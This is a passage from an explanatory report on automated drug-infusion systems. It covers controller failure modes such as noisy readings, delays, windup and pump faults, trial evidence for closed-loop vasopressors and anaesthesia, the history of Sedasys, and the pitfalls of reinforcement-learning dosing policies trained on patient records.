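| 100–110% | Nothing | 25 micrograms phenylephrine or 2 mg ephedrine |
| 90–100% | 25 micrograms or 2 mg | 25 micrograms or 2 mg |
| 80–90% | 50 micrograms or 4 mg | 50 micrograms or 4 mg |
| Below 80% | 50 micrograms or 4 mg | 75 micrograms or 6 mg |
| Time to inject | 30 seconds | 4.5 to 13.5 seconds if falling, 30 seconds if rising |

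The advanced version did worse than DIVA, with an MDAPE of 13.1% against 9.5% and wobble of 8.3% against 6.3%. More of its readings fell below 80% of baseline (8.8% against 5.8%), although about four in five women in each group had at least one such reading. The trial's counts imply a larger difference in readings above 120% of baseline (about 17% against 9%), so most of the lost accuracy came from blood pressure that was too high.

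Felippe and colleagues blame the trend calculation. They think the finger cuff's signal was so noisy that ADIVA mistook random variation for a real fall in blood pressure and overshot. This is plausible because ten seconds covers only two or three breaths, and breathing itself raises and lowers blood pressure. Injecting faster also had little potential benefit, since a fast injection finishes at most about 25 seconds sooner and phenylephrine takes one to three minutes to work.

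The trial shows that a more elaborate controller can perform worse than a simple one, but it cannot show that the trend calculation was responsible, because ADIVA also started treatment earlier than DIVA and gave larger doses for severe falls in blood pressure. Tan and colleagues suggest that the early doses and the rapid injections may both have contributed. But women on ADIVA received less phenylephrine, a median of 100 micrograms compared with 150 on DIVA, which doesn't fit the early-dose explanation well. A trial that changed only the speed of injection would show whether rapid injection was responsible.

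### False readings

Movement is a common cause of false readings. In the 2007 caesarean study, monitoring failures interrupted the system in 7 of 60 women, mostly because of shivering. A false reading especially disrupts a controller with a derivative term. Suppose the dog controller had no filter and a knock to the tubing made the pressure appear to drop by 5 mmHg between two updates. The derivative term alone would add 0.96 micrograms per kilogram per minute, almost the maximum dose. With the filter, the smoothed pressure would fall by only 0.9 mmHg in those two seconds, and the derivative term would add about 0.17.

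Filtering also delays the response to a real fall in pressure, so engineers add checks that act faster. Software can reject pressures that no living patient could have, or changes too sudden to be real. It can also score the quality of the signal and make smaller dose changes when the score is low. These checks can all fail because a real collapse can look very much like a fault, and a controller that ignores every sudden fall will leave some patients untreated when they need treatment immediately.

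Drift is harder to catch because the reading moves away from the true pressure gradually, so each value looks plausible and the graph looks smooth. Finger cuffs are prone to drift when the blood vessels in the hand narrow, and vasopressors narrow them. If the cuff then reads too low, the controller gives more vasopressor, which may narrow the vessels and distort the reading further. The main safeguard is a second, independent measurement. An arm cuff can check the pressure every few minutes, and the system can return control to staff if the two readings differ by more than a set amount.

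### Old readings and oscillation

An accurate reading can be out of date by the time the controller uses it. Ngan Kee, Tam and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-loop feedback computer-controlled phenylephrine for maintenance of blood pressure during spinal anesthesia*, found a mild form of this problem in a trial with 214 women. Both groups had the same dosing rule and an arm cuff set to inflate every minute. In one group the pump ran continuously, and in the other it injected one minute's worth of drug after each reading. The continuous group received more phenylephrine, which the researchers linked to the time the cuff took to measure. If a reading takes an extra 20 seconds, a continuous pump keeps running at the old rate for that time, whereas the injections stay the same size. Median absolute performance error (MDAPE) was 5.39% with the continuous infusion and 4.38% with injections, a small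 difference that did not affect the women's or babies' outcomes.

A reading that stops updating is more dangerous. During Sasaki and colleagues' experiments, the part of the computer that digitises the pressure signal froze. They had already switched the controller off, so they lost only some data. Had it frozen earlier, the controller might have kept adjusting the dose based on an outdated pressure reading. To prevent this, software can timestamp every reading and ignore any that is too old. Reusing the last value may be acceptable for a few seconds, but Felippe and colleagues consider it hazardous over a long gap. For arm cuffs, they recommend notifying a clinician when two readings in a row are missing.

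Even a short, constant delay can make a controller oscillate. In a simplified example, a patient's pressure is 50 mmHg without treatment and rises by 2 mmHg for each millilitre an hour of drug. Every minute, the controller raises the rate by 0.4 millilitres an hour for each mmHg the reading is below the target of 70, or lowers it by the same amount for each mmHg above. The table shows the patient's true pressure with up-to-date readings, with readings one minute old, and with the same delay but half the adjustment.

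| Minute | Up-to-date readings | One minute old | One minute old, half the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 66 | 66 | 58 |
| 2 | 69 | 82 | 66 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | 71 |
| 4 | 70 | 76 | 72 |
| 5 | 70 | 63 | 72 |
| 6 | 70 | 59 | 71 |
| 7 | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| 8 | 70 | 73 | 70 |

With up-to-date readings, the controller reaches the target in three minutes. With readings a minute old, it makes a second large increase before the effect of the first appears, overshoots to 85, and then overcorrects to 59. Only the delay differs, since the sensor is accurate, the pump delivers the dose it is set to, and the formula is the same. Felippe and colleagues warn that a controller tested with one monitor and pump may become unsafe with another pair that takes longer to pass on data.

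The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to make smaller adjustments and accept a slower start. To choose the size of the adjustments, engineers need to know how the body responds. Wassar, Luspay and colleagues measured this response in pigs in *Automatic control of arterial pressure for hypotensive patients using phenylephrine*, and described it as a fixed delay followed by a gradual approach to the new pressure. A controller can also leave the rate alone when the pressure is close to the target, or wait a minimum time between changes. It can also track how much of the drug it has given has yet to act, which FDA suggests as a possible limit on dosing.

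*Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* reports a trial of an early controller for weaning ICU patients off norepinephrine. The computer changed the infusion rate only once every seven minutes, an unusually long wait, and by at most 20% without human oversight. This limit slows an increase but doesn't cap the total. Four maximum increases in a row would slightly more than double the dose in under half an hour.

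### Integral windup

Integral windup is a different kind of delay, caused by the controller's running total of past errors. Suppose the dog's pump is already at its maximum rate and the pressure stays 20 mmHg below target for ten minutes. The pump cannot deliver more, but the integral term keeps growing. When the pressure recovers, this total keeps the dose high, and the total shrinks only while the pressure is above target. If the pressure were 10 mmHg too high, the error accumulated in those ten minutes would take twenty minutes to cancel.

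The same thing can happen if a sensor fails and the software keeps using a low value. The remedy, called anti-windup, is to stop the integral from growing whenever the pump is at its limit or the reading is missing. The dog controller's rule of stopping the pump when pressure is more than 10 mmHg above target would also limit the overshoot, but it would not prevent the pressure from staying just below that threshold for a long time.

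### Lost commands and hidden pump faults

An automatic infusion controller can fail by losing contact with its pump. In Joosten and colleagues' study, the software that passed commands to the pump lost contact with it eight times in 6 of the 20 patients, or about once every eight hours of operation. An alarm sounded each time, and restarting the system fixed the problem in under two minutes. No patient had a major complication, but an investigator whose only job was to supervise the system was in the room throughout. A nurse looking after several patients might well take longer to fix the problem.

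The basic safeguard is for the controller and pump to exchange regular signals, so that each can detect when the other stops sending them. The pump should also confirm every command, because sending a new rate doesn't guarantee that the pump has adopted it. Joosten and colleagues kept a second norepinephrine pump connected and set to zero for staff to use by hand, but they never needed it. A later feasibility study with a version of the same controller, *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, used the same precaution.

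Feedback can also hide a faulty pump. If a defective tubing set delivers only half the rate shown on the screen, the patient's blood pressure falls, the controller doubles the commanded rate, and the pressure returns to target. The recorded dose is now twice the real one. If a nurse then replaces the tubing, the patient receives twice the dose needed until the controller cuts it back. Monitoring the pump's actual flow separately would reveal the fault.

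### Two controllers on one patient

Two controllers can each work properly and still interfere with each other. The FDA gives the example of one that manages blood pressure and another that manages the depth of anaesthesia. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so if the anaesthesia controller raises the propofol dose, the pressure controller will respond with more norepinephrine. Changes in blood flow to the brain, and vasopressors themselves, can affect the brain-wave signal that guides the propofol. In the worst case, both doses rise while both readings stay near their targets.

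Nihon Kohden's plan to add a blood-pressure system to AsisTIVA would create this kind of pairing. Testing each controller separately would not be enough, because the problem arises only when both are running. Engineers can test them together, make one respond more slowly, adjust each for the other's recent dose changes, or set an alarm for when both doses are rising. DIVA avoids part of the problem by using one set of rules to choose between its two drugs.

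### A false low reading, step by step

The patient recovering from bowel surgery is now on a closed-loop device. She is receiving 9 millilitres of norepinephrine an hour, which keeps her mean arterial pressure at the target of 65 mmHg. A transducer clipped to a pole beside the bed measures the pressure through an arterial catheter. The transducer has to be level with her heart, because the weight of the fluid in the tubing affects the reading.

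Somebody lowers the bed by 20 centimetres and forgets to move the transducer. The transducer is now too high, so it reads about 15 mmHg too low. Her true pressure is still 65, but the monitor displays 50.

The software first checks whether 50 is a possible pressure. The reading passes because many very ill patients have a pressure that low. The filter smooths out the sudden drop but cannot remove it because the false value persists, and within half a minute the controller is treating that value as real.

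The example assumes that each extra millilitre an hour raises her pressure by 2.5 mmHg, and that a safety rule lets the infusion rate rise by at most 1 millilitre an hour each minute. For simplicity, it also assumes that the drug acts immediately.

| Minutes after the bed moves | Pump rate (ml/h) | True pressure | Displayed pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 65 | 50 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 13 | 75 | 60 |
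| 6 | 15 | 80 | 65 |

After six minutes the display reads 65 and the controller stops raising the dose. In practice it would probably overshoot somewhat first, because norepinephrine takes several minutes to act fully. The patient's true pressure is now 80, and she is receiving two thirds more drug than she needs. No pressure alarm sounds. Her MDAPE from this point on would be close to zero, because researchers calculate it from the same false readings the controller uses.

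A pressure of 80 would not harm most patients, though it could matter for someone at risk of bleeding. An error of 40 centimetres would raise the patient's pressure to about 95.

Moving the transducer back is also risky. When a nurse does this, the displayed pressure jumps from 65 to 80 mmHg. If the device follows the dog controller's rule, it stops the pump at once because the pressure is more than 10 mmHg above target. But the patient still needs 9 millilitres an hour, so her pressure could fall well below 65 before a restarted infusion takes effect. Reducing the rate gradually would be safer.

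An arm cuff offers the best chance of catching the original error, because it moves with the patient. If it inflates every five minutes, it will show a pressure about 15 mmHg above the catheter's before the dose has finished rising. A ceiling of 12 millilitres an hour would also help by stopping the increase after three minutes and alerting the staff. But they would see a pressure of 57 or 58 mmHg on the display and a pump at its limit, and unless somebody checked the transducer, the obvious response would be to raise the ceiling.

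## What trials of automatic infusion have shown

Randomised trials show fairly clearly that closed-loop devices keep blood pressure or depth of anaesthesia closer to a target than people do. Most of the trials were small and short, so they give much weaker evidence on whether patients recover better, and almost none on how often a device might fail dangerously.

### Six trials of closed-loop vasopressors

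A July 2026 meta-analysis by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pools the six vasopressor trials mentioned earlier, which had 215 participants in total. The table gives its main results with 95% intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data. A risk ratio below 1 means fewer events with the device.

| Outcome | Device compared with hand titration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 34 percentage points more | 20 to 47 more |
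| Time with low pressure | 18 points less | 8 to 29 less |
| Time with high pressure | 10 points less | 22 less to 2 more |
| Major adverse events | Risk ratio 0.73 | 0.15 to 3.44 |
| Minor adverse events | Risk ratio 1.08 | 0.46 to 2.53 |

A gain of 34 percentage points is about 40 more minutes in the target range over two hours. The effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the benefit varied a lot between trials, partly because they measured different things. "Low pressure" meant below 65 mmHg in one trial, below 80 in another, and below 90% of the patient's usual pressure in two more. One trial also automated fluids, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the vasopressor controller.

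Only three trials reported major adverse events. The interval for the devices' effect on these events runs from an 85% reduction to more than a tripling, so we can't tell from the trials whether the devices make them more or less common. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as moderate, which seems generous. They found no clear difference in the total dose of norepinephrine, and none of the trials that compared time in intensive care found a significant difference.

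### Two hours after major surgery

Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues (2024), in *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system*, studied 53 patients at two French hospitals. Three quarters had just had a liver transplant. The patients arrived in the ICU sedated and on a ventilator, and the trial began 15 minutes later. For the next two hours, nurses adjusted the norepinephrine by hand for 27 patients, while a laptop running Windows 7 controlled the syringe pump for the other 26. Both groups had a target mean arterial pressure of 80 to 90 mmHg. An investigator stayed in the room for safety, and the controller did not fail.

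The median patient on the device spent 80% of the time in the target range, compared with 42% for patients managed by nurses. Pressure was below 80 for 1% of the time with the device and 26% without it. But the median time below 65 was zero in both groups, so most of the difference came from pressures between 65 and 80. Some other trials would have counted many of those pressures as normal. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that the target was higher than usual and that the nurses may have been used to aiming lower.

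The researchers scored both groups with the same type of monitor that supplied the controller's readings, so the scores would not have revealed a misplaced transducer.

Major complications affected 13 patients in the device group and 12 in the other. Two hours of better control was unlikely to change much after operations that typically lasted seven hours. Three of the researchers part-own Sironis, which developed the controller but did not fund the trial.

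### Weaning patients off norepinephrine

*Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* followed patients for much longer. Its 39 participants had septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. The controller used fuzzy logic, a set of rules that treats descriptions such as "slightly low" as matters of degree. It adjusted the infusion every seven minutes, using the median of 42 blood pressure readings each time.

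ICU staff could take over at any time, and a study manager was on call day and night. If the infusion was running above 1 milligram an hour, two consecutive changes of 20% set off an alarm, and a clinician had to examine the patient and approve or reject the change. The unchecked doubling described earlier could therefore happen only at lower rates. Most patients probably started above 1 milligram an hour, since the average was roughly 2.4 in one group and 3.4 in the other.

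Patients on the device received norepinephrine for a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for those whose doctors adjusted the dose. The researchers used time on the drug as their measure of how long shock lasted. But the controller repeatedly recalculated the dose, whereas the ICU had no weaning protocol for its nurses, so some patients in the comparison group may have stayed on norepinephrine after they stopped needing it. An instruction to try a lower dose every hour might have achieved part of the same reduction.

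Spending less time on a drug that can cause gangrene is a benefit, but it led to no detectable difference in survival or time on a ventilator. Seven patients in each group had died by day 28.

### What 215 patients cannot rule out

Suppose a device has a fault that kills a proportion p of the patients treated with it. The chance that n patients in a row all escape is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no deaths from the fault:

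(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Patients treated without the event | Highest risk still plausible |
|---|---|
| 105 | 1 in 35 |
| 215 | 1 in 72 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 215 patients, the upper limit on the risk of death from a malfunction is about 1.4%. That limit is too low for the vasopressor trials, because only about 105 of the participants were on a device. If none of them died of a malfunction, the true risk could still be nearly 3%. Nobody expects it to be that high, but this expectation is based on engineering and laboratory testing, because the trials are too small to show that the risk is lower.

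Counting hours instead of patients gives a similar result. If each operation lasted four hours, the six trials together included roughly 800 hours of automatic control. By the rule of three, the rate of fatal malfunctions could still be as high as one every 270 hours or so, which is about 11 days of continuous use. About two thirds of those 800 hours come from the septic shock trial, whose controller had a different design from the one Coeckelenbergh and colleagues tested.

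Supervision makes it harder for trials to show how often automatic infusion would cause deaths in ordinary use. An investigator who notices a frozen reading and fixes it within a minute can prevent a death that the same fault might cause when the patient's nurse is busy at another bed. Trials can partly make up for this by reporting every fault and every time someone took over from the system, because these events are much more common than deaths.

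### Automated anaesthesia in Japan

The non-inferiority trial that led to AsisTIVA's approval in Japan had 123 participants at five hospitals. This type of trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the usual one by more than a set margin. According to PMDA, sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the operation with the software, compared with 65% when anaesthesiologists adjusted the drugs themselves. Patients in the two groups took about the same time to wake up.

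PMDA found no serious adverse events that it could link to the software, but judged the safety evidence insufficient. Most of the operations were fairly short, and only two patients in the automated group had severe disease affecting the whole body. The regulator therefore required Nihon Kohden to collect reports from hospitals of adverse events and malfunctions for four years and eight months after approval.

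The main analysis excluded one patient because somebody had swapped the pumps for the painkiller and the muscle relaxant. Excluding this patient may make sense when comparing how well two methods control anaesthesia, but the error matters for safety because software that calculates a dose of painkiller will instead deliver a drug that paralyses the patient.

A broader meta-analysis covers 17 trials of automated anaesthesia with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports that automation increased the time patients spent within 10 points of the target bispectral index, a brain-wave measure of anaesthetic depth, by 17.6%. It also reduced the time they spent too deeply anaesthetised, and staff could remove their breathing tubes sooner. The researchers concluded that these systems have a better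 safety profile, which goes further than the results. Although very deep anaesthesia may be harmful, the bispectral index measures harm only indirectly.

### Adding automatic fluids

In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) tested adding automatic fluid control to AsisTIVA in 79 fairly healthy patients at two Japanese hospitals. AsisTIVA ran the anaesthesia for every patient, and all automatically received 100 micrograms of phenylephrine whenever mean arterial pressure (MAP) fell below 65 mmHg. The two groups differed only in how fluids were controlled. In one group, the software sped up the drip to 1,200 millilitres an hour if both MAP and the estimated amount of blood pumped per heartbeat were too low, while in the other the anaesthesiologist managed the fluids.

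Mean arterial pressure was at or above 65 mm Hg for 82.0% of the time with automatic fluids and 79.9% with manual control. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a result up to 5 percentage points worse, and the lower limit of the confidence interval was 4.7 points worse, so the system narrowly met that standard. Both groups spent about a fifth of the time below 65 mm Hg. The arm cuff inflated only every two and a half minutes, and patients received the vasopressor only after their pressure had fallen.

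In 5 of the 39 patients assigned to automatic fluids, five consecutive phenylephrine injections failed to raise blood pressure enough, and the anaesthesiologist had to take over. Five low readings in a row span at least ten minutes, so the handover came late, and in the patients who were hardest to treat. None of them came to harm, but they were healthy and having low-risk surgery.

The researchers also recorded three malfunctions in delivering rocuronium, the muscle relaxant. One pump gave a blockage alarm and stopped. In another patient, propofol flowed back up the line, and the rocuronium did not arrive even though its syringe was moving. In the third, somebody had attached an electrode incorrectly, so the software could not accurately measure muscle relaxation, and the patient moved. According to Matsuki and colleagues, none of these was a defect in the experimental fluid system, but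 a hospital would still have to deal with all three.

### The rise and fall of Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave patients propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Propofol's US label restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys was meant to let other doctors and nurses give propofol for light or moderate sedation.

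FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes a cautiously designed machine for giving propofol. After a clinician entered an infusion rate, the machine gave a calculated starting dose over three minutes, then continued at the entered rate. It repeatedly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset and limited further increases according to the response. If oxygen levels or breathing began to fall, it paused the propofol and later restarted it at a lower rate. If they fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The software could reduce the dose, but only a clinician could raise it above the rate already entered. This design works because stopping propofol during a colonoscopy is usually safe, unlike stopping norepinephrine.

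The machine was approved only for adults who were healthy or had mild disease. The starting infusion rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and staff had to wait three minutes between increases. That maximum equals 4.5 milligrams per kilogram per hour, which is within the range that keeps surgical patients asleep, so even the permitted doses could sedate some people too deeply.

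In a trial of 1,000 patients, nurses directed by a gastroenterologist used either Sedasys or the standard combination of a sedative and an opioid. The main outcome combined how far, how long and how often oxygen levels fell. During colonoscopy, this measure averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with standard care. The difference in upper digestive examinations was smaller and could have been due to chance. But deeper sedation than intended was more common with Sedasys.

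Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) announced that the machine reduced the risks associated with oversedation, while the FDA summary lists deeper-than-intended sedation as the machine's main risk. Both statements have some basis in the trial, since patients had less trouble with low oxygen despite more episodes of deep sedation, but the announcement's wording is misleading.

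An expert panel recommended approving Sedasys in May 2009, but AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA then rejected it and the company appealed. Europe and Canada approved the machine in 2010. The FDA approved it in May 2013 but required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available.

The company could have had this restriction lifted by completing two further studies. One had to enrol 7,430 patients to show, with 99% confidence, that anaesthesia professionals needed to rescue no more than 1 in 1,000. For 95% confidence and no rescues, the rule of three gives a sample of 3,000. Requiring 99% confidence raises this to about 4,600, and allowing for one rescue, as the plan did, raises it to about 6,600, before accounting for any dropouts. In the other study, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm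 could have kept the restriction in place.

Sedasys sold poorly. According to Gizmodo Australia, only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that Sedasys could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200, and that the American Society of Anesthesiologists had campaigned against it. Keeping an anaesthesia professional on site would presumably have reduced the saving.

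The machine was also recalled in May 2015, in the FDA's most serious class. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* reports that some hospitals had used disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions, which damaged the plastic of the control unit. In March 2016 Ethicon announced that it was leaving the business. AORN reports that the company denied safety had played any part, and poor sales are enough to explain the decision. The withdrawal is not evidence that automated sedation harmed patients. But with only four hospitals using Sedasys, there was little chance to learn how safe it was in routine use.

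### Approvals and current research

The table shows how far the main systems have got. PMDA noted in August 2022 that no other country had approved AsisTIVA.

| System | What it controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside artificial pancreas | Blood sugar | In Japanese hospitals since 1987 |
| AsisTIVA | Propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium | Approved in Japan in 2022, on sale since 2023 |
| Sedasys | Propofol for light or moderate sedation | Approved in the US in 2013, withdrawn in 2016 |
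| Fluid control added to AsisTIVA | Intravenous fluid | Trial of 79 patients, 2025 |
| Closed-loop norepinephrine | Blood pressure | Six small randomised trials |
| Combined shock treatment | Norepinephrine, vasopressin and fluid | Tested in eight dogs, 2026 |

Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, searched for trials up to November 2022 and called the technology a research tool with uncertain risks and benefits. That is still a fair description of closed-loop vasopressors. Matsuki and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the best-known system for giving vasopressors and fluids together was not yet ready for clinical use.

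The system for combined shock treatment is at an even earlier stage. In *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, the software starts vasopressin by itself once the norepinephrine rate exceeds 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. Because the software can start a drug as well as adjust one that a doctor has already started, a fault could give a patient a new drug or a wrong dose.

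### Does reaching the target help the patient?

The best-known warning comes from blood sugar control. In 2001 a Belgian trial reported that keeping ICU patients' glucose close to normal with intravenous insulin reduced deaths, and many hospitals adopted the practice. The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, compared a target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre with a target of 180 or less in 6,104 ICU patients. Staff adjusted the insulin by hand, following computerised instructions.

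Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients with the tight target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. That is about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. Severe low blood sugar affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group. Tight control would have looked successful if it had been judged by how close patients came to normal glucose.

The trial does not show why more patients died. A good closed-loop device might reach the same target more safely if low blood sugar was the cause, but a more accurate device would make things worse if the target itself was harmful. Researchers have since tested automatic glucose control in surgical patients, for example in *Perioperative Fully Closed-loop Versus Usual Care Glucose Management in Adults* (Krutkyte, Goerg and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at two centres. Separating the two explanations would take a trial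 large enough to compare deaths.

Patients whose blood pressure falls may be sicker to begin with, so preventing the fall may not prevent all the organ injuries associated with it. Higher pressure targets may even do harm. ReachMD's *Reevaluating Mean Arterial Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of four trials with 3,873 patients whose blood vessels had widened dangerously. Patients with higher targets were about 10% more likely to die within 28 days, with an interval from 1% to 19%. The lower end is close to no effect, and the finding may not apply to people recovering from liver surgery. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a device holding pressure at 85 helps patients more than a nurse who lets it drift to 75.

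A trial that counted complications instead of minutes in range could settle this, but it would have to be much larger. In the study by Coeckelenbergh and colleagues, about 47% of patients had a major complication. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 37%, researchers would need about 380 patients in each group, or three and a half times as many as in all six vasopressor trials.

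## Dosing rules learned from patient records

The controllers in those trials all work towards a target number that a person has chosen, and that number may be the wrong one. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, can work without such a target. A computer searches the records of past patients for treatments that tended to lead to survival, and uses them to form a rule, called a policy, for choosing the next dose. Researchers have published dozens of policies for use in healthcare but have tried very few on patients.

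### How a computer derives a policy

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the method using sepsis as an example. They divide the records of 19,275 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks. Each block has a state, an action and a reward. The state summarises the patient's condition using 47 features, such as vital signs and test results. The action is the treatment, which is one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressor. The reward is zero until the end of the record, when it is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

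The computer then works backwards from the outcomes to give each state a value, which is the average reward that patients in that state can expect. Suppose that, of the patients in one state who received a high dose, 70% moved to a state worth 60 and 30% moved to a state worth −20. The high dose is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. If a low dose led to each state half the time, it is worth 20, so the policy recommends the high dose.

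Comparing patients who got a high dose with those who got a low one only works if the two groups were otherwise similar. Doctors usually give more of a drug to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, and they may judge how sick someone is from a sign that nobody recorded, such as skin colour. Statisticians call this confounding, and no calculation on the records can rule it out.

Gaps in the records also cause problems. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records held no examples of leaving them untreated, and so no evidence that doing so was harmful.

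### Judging a policy without using it

Trying an untested policy on patients just to see how it performs would be unethical, so researchers estimate its value from old records. This is called off-policy evaluation. A common method looks for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and gives each patient a weight:

weight = product, over all decisions, of (chance that the policy gives this dose ÷ chance that doctors give it)

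If the policy always gives the same dose in the same state, a patient whose doctor departs from it even once gets a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate. Patients in the sepsis data had 13 decisions on average. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, the chance of agreeing on all 13 would be 1 in 8,192. The researchers kept about 3,900 patients for testing, so the estimate would probably rest on one patient or none.

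More elaborate methods extract more information from the data but add new errors. Some of Gottesman and colleagues' estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible values. Another method put the policy's value at about 70, which is implausibly high. Because the researchers discounted later rewards by 5% per block, the policy would score only about 50 even if nobody died, unless it also made patients' stays much shorter.

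In a simulator, researchers can check an off-policy estimate by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which off-policy evaluation overestimated a policy that performed poorly when they ran it on simulated sepsis patients. The simulation was simple, but with real patients the researchers would have had only the inflated estimate.

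### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the team trained it on data from 17,083 patients with sepsis. It sorts a patient into one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluid and norepinephrine for each four-hour block.

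The main result was that patients died less often when their doses matched the AI Clinician's suggestions. The prescribers had never seen these suggestions, and matching doses may have been more common in patients who were easier to treat. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* nevertheless describes the prescribers as following the AI Clinician, and infers that such dosing beats "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians".

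In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues used their own model and a smaller set of patients, and found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the evaluation discards everyone who received a drug, so the no-drug policy's score comes from the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, which would be odd if the same bias were affecting its recommendations. They defend their policy fairly, but they concede that the evaluation method can give a high score to a policy that would be disastrous for patients in shock.

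The team had also restricted the AI Clinician to doses that doctors used fairly often, which should prevent it from recommending no treatment for the sickest patients. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched its recommendation. But 5% is a low threshold, and there was even less evidence in the other 237 states. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of how patients change predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the real rate of 22.5%. That prediction came from simulating the doctors' decisions, so it doesn't show whether the model correctly predicts what would happen under different decisions.

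Chance can also affect the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with an algorithm that starts from random points, then repeated the process four times on the same data. The new policies matched the original policy's treatment only 26% of the time.

The AI Clinician's developers accepted much of this. Three of them had co-written the 2018 paper by Gottesman's group, and in their reply to Jeter, the developers called the system "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly. Some of the developers later took part in a safety assessment, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four hazards in sepsis treatment. Checking for particular dangerous recommendations avoids relying on a single average score.

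A good average score can hide weaker results for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a newer model on 6,928 past patients. The model looks up similar patients and recommends whichever of 12 treatment plans has the lowest estimated mortality. On a scale combining survival with changes in severity, it scored 2.97 points better than doctors overall (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points worse. That interval runs from 6.24 points worse to 1.38 better, so the model may not be worse than doctors for these patients, but its advantage had shrunk significantly. Doctors most want help with these patients, since guidelines already cover the simple cases.

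### Rewarding pain relief alone

A policy also depends on what its designers reward. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on records from the same 47,144 intensive care stays. Each recommends hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other types of sedative. One policy aims only to reduce pain. The other also aims to prevent death up to 30 days after discharge. In simplified form, the rewards are:

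pain-only reward each hour = −(pain score ÷ maximum score) ÷ hours of stay

joint reward = the same, with a further −10 at the end if the patient dies

The table applies them to two invented patients.

| Average pain | Outcome | Pain-only total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of maximum | Survived | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% of maximum | Died | −0.2 | −10.2 |

Under the pain-only reward, the patient who died counts as the better result.

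Closer agreement between doctors' actual doses and either policy was associated with less pain. But closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with slightly higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than doctors had given, and the joint policy recommended roughly the reverse.

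These correlations do not show that the pain-only policy would kill patients. Doctors often give generous opioids to people who are already dying, to keep them comfortable. If the data included such patients, opioid-heavy dosing would be correlated with death even if it caused no deaths. The joint policy's better result also partly reflects its training, because the computer had learned from similar records which doses were associated with survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary. The stronger lesson for design is that a reward that ignores death does not train the computer to avoid it.

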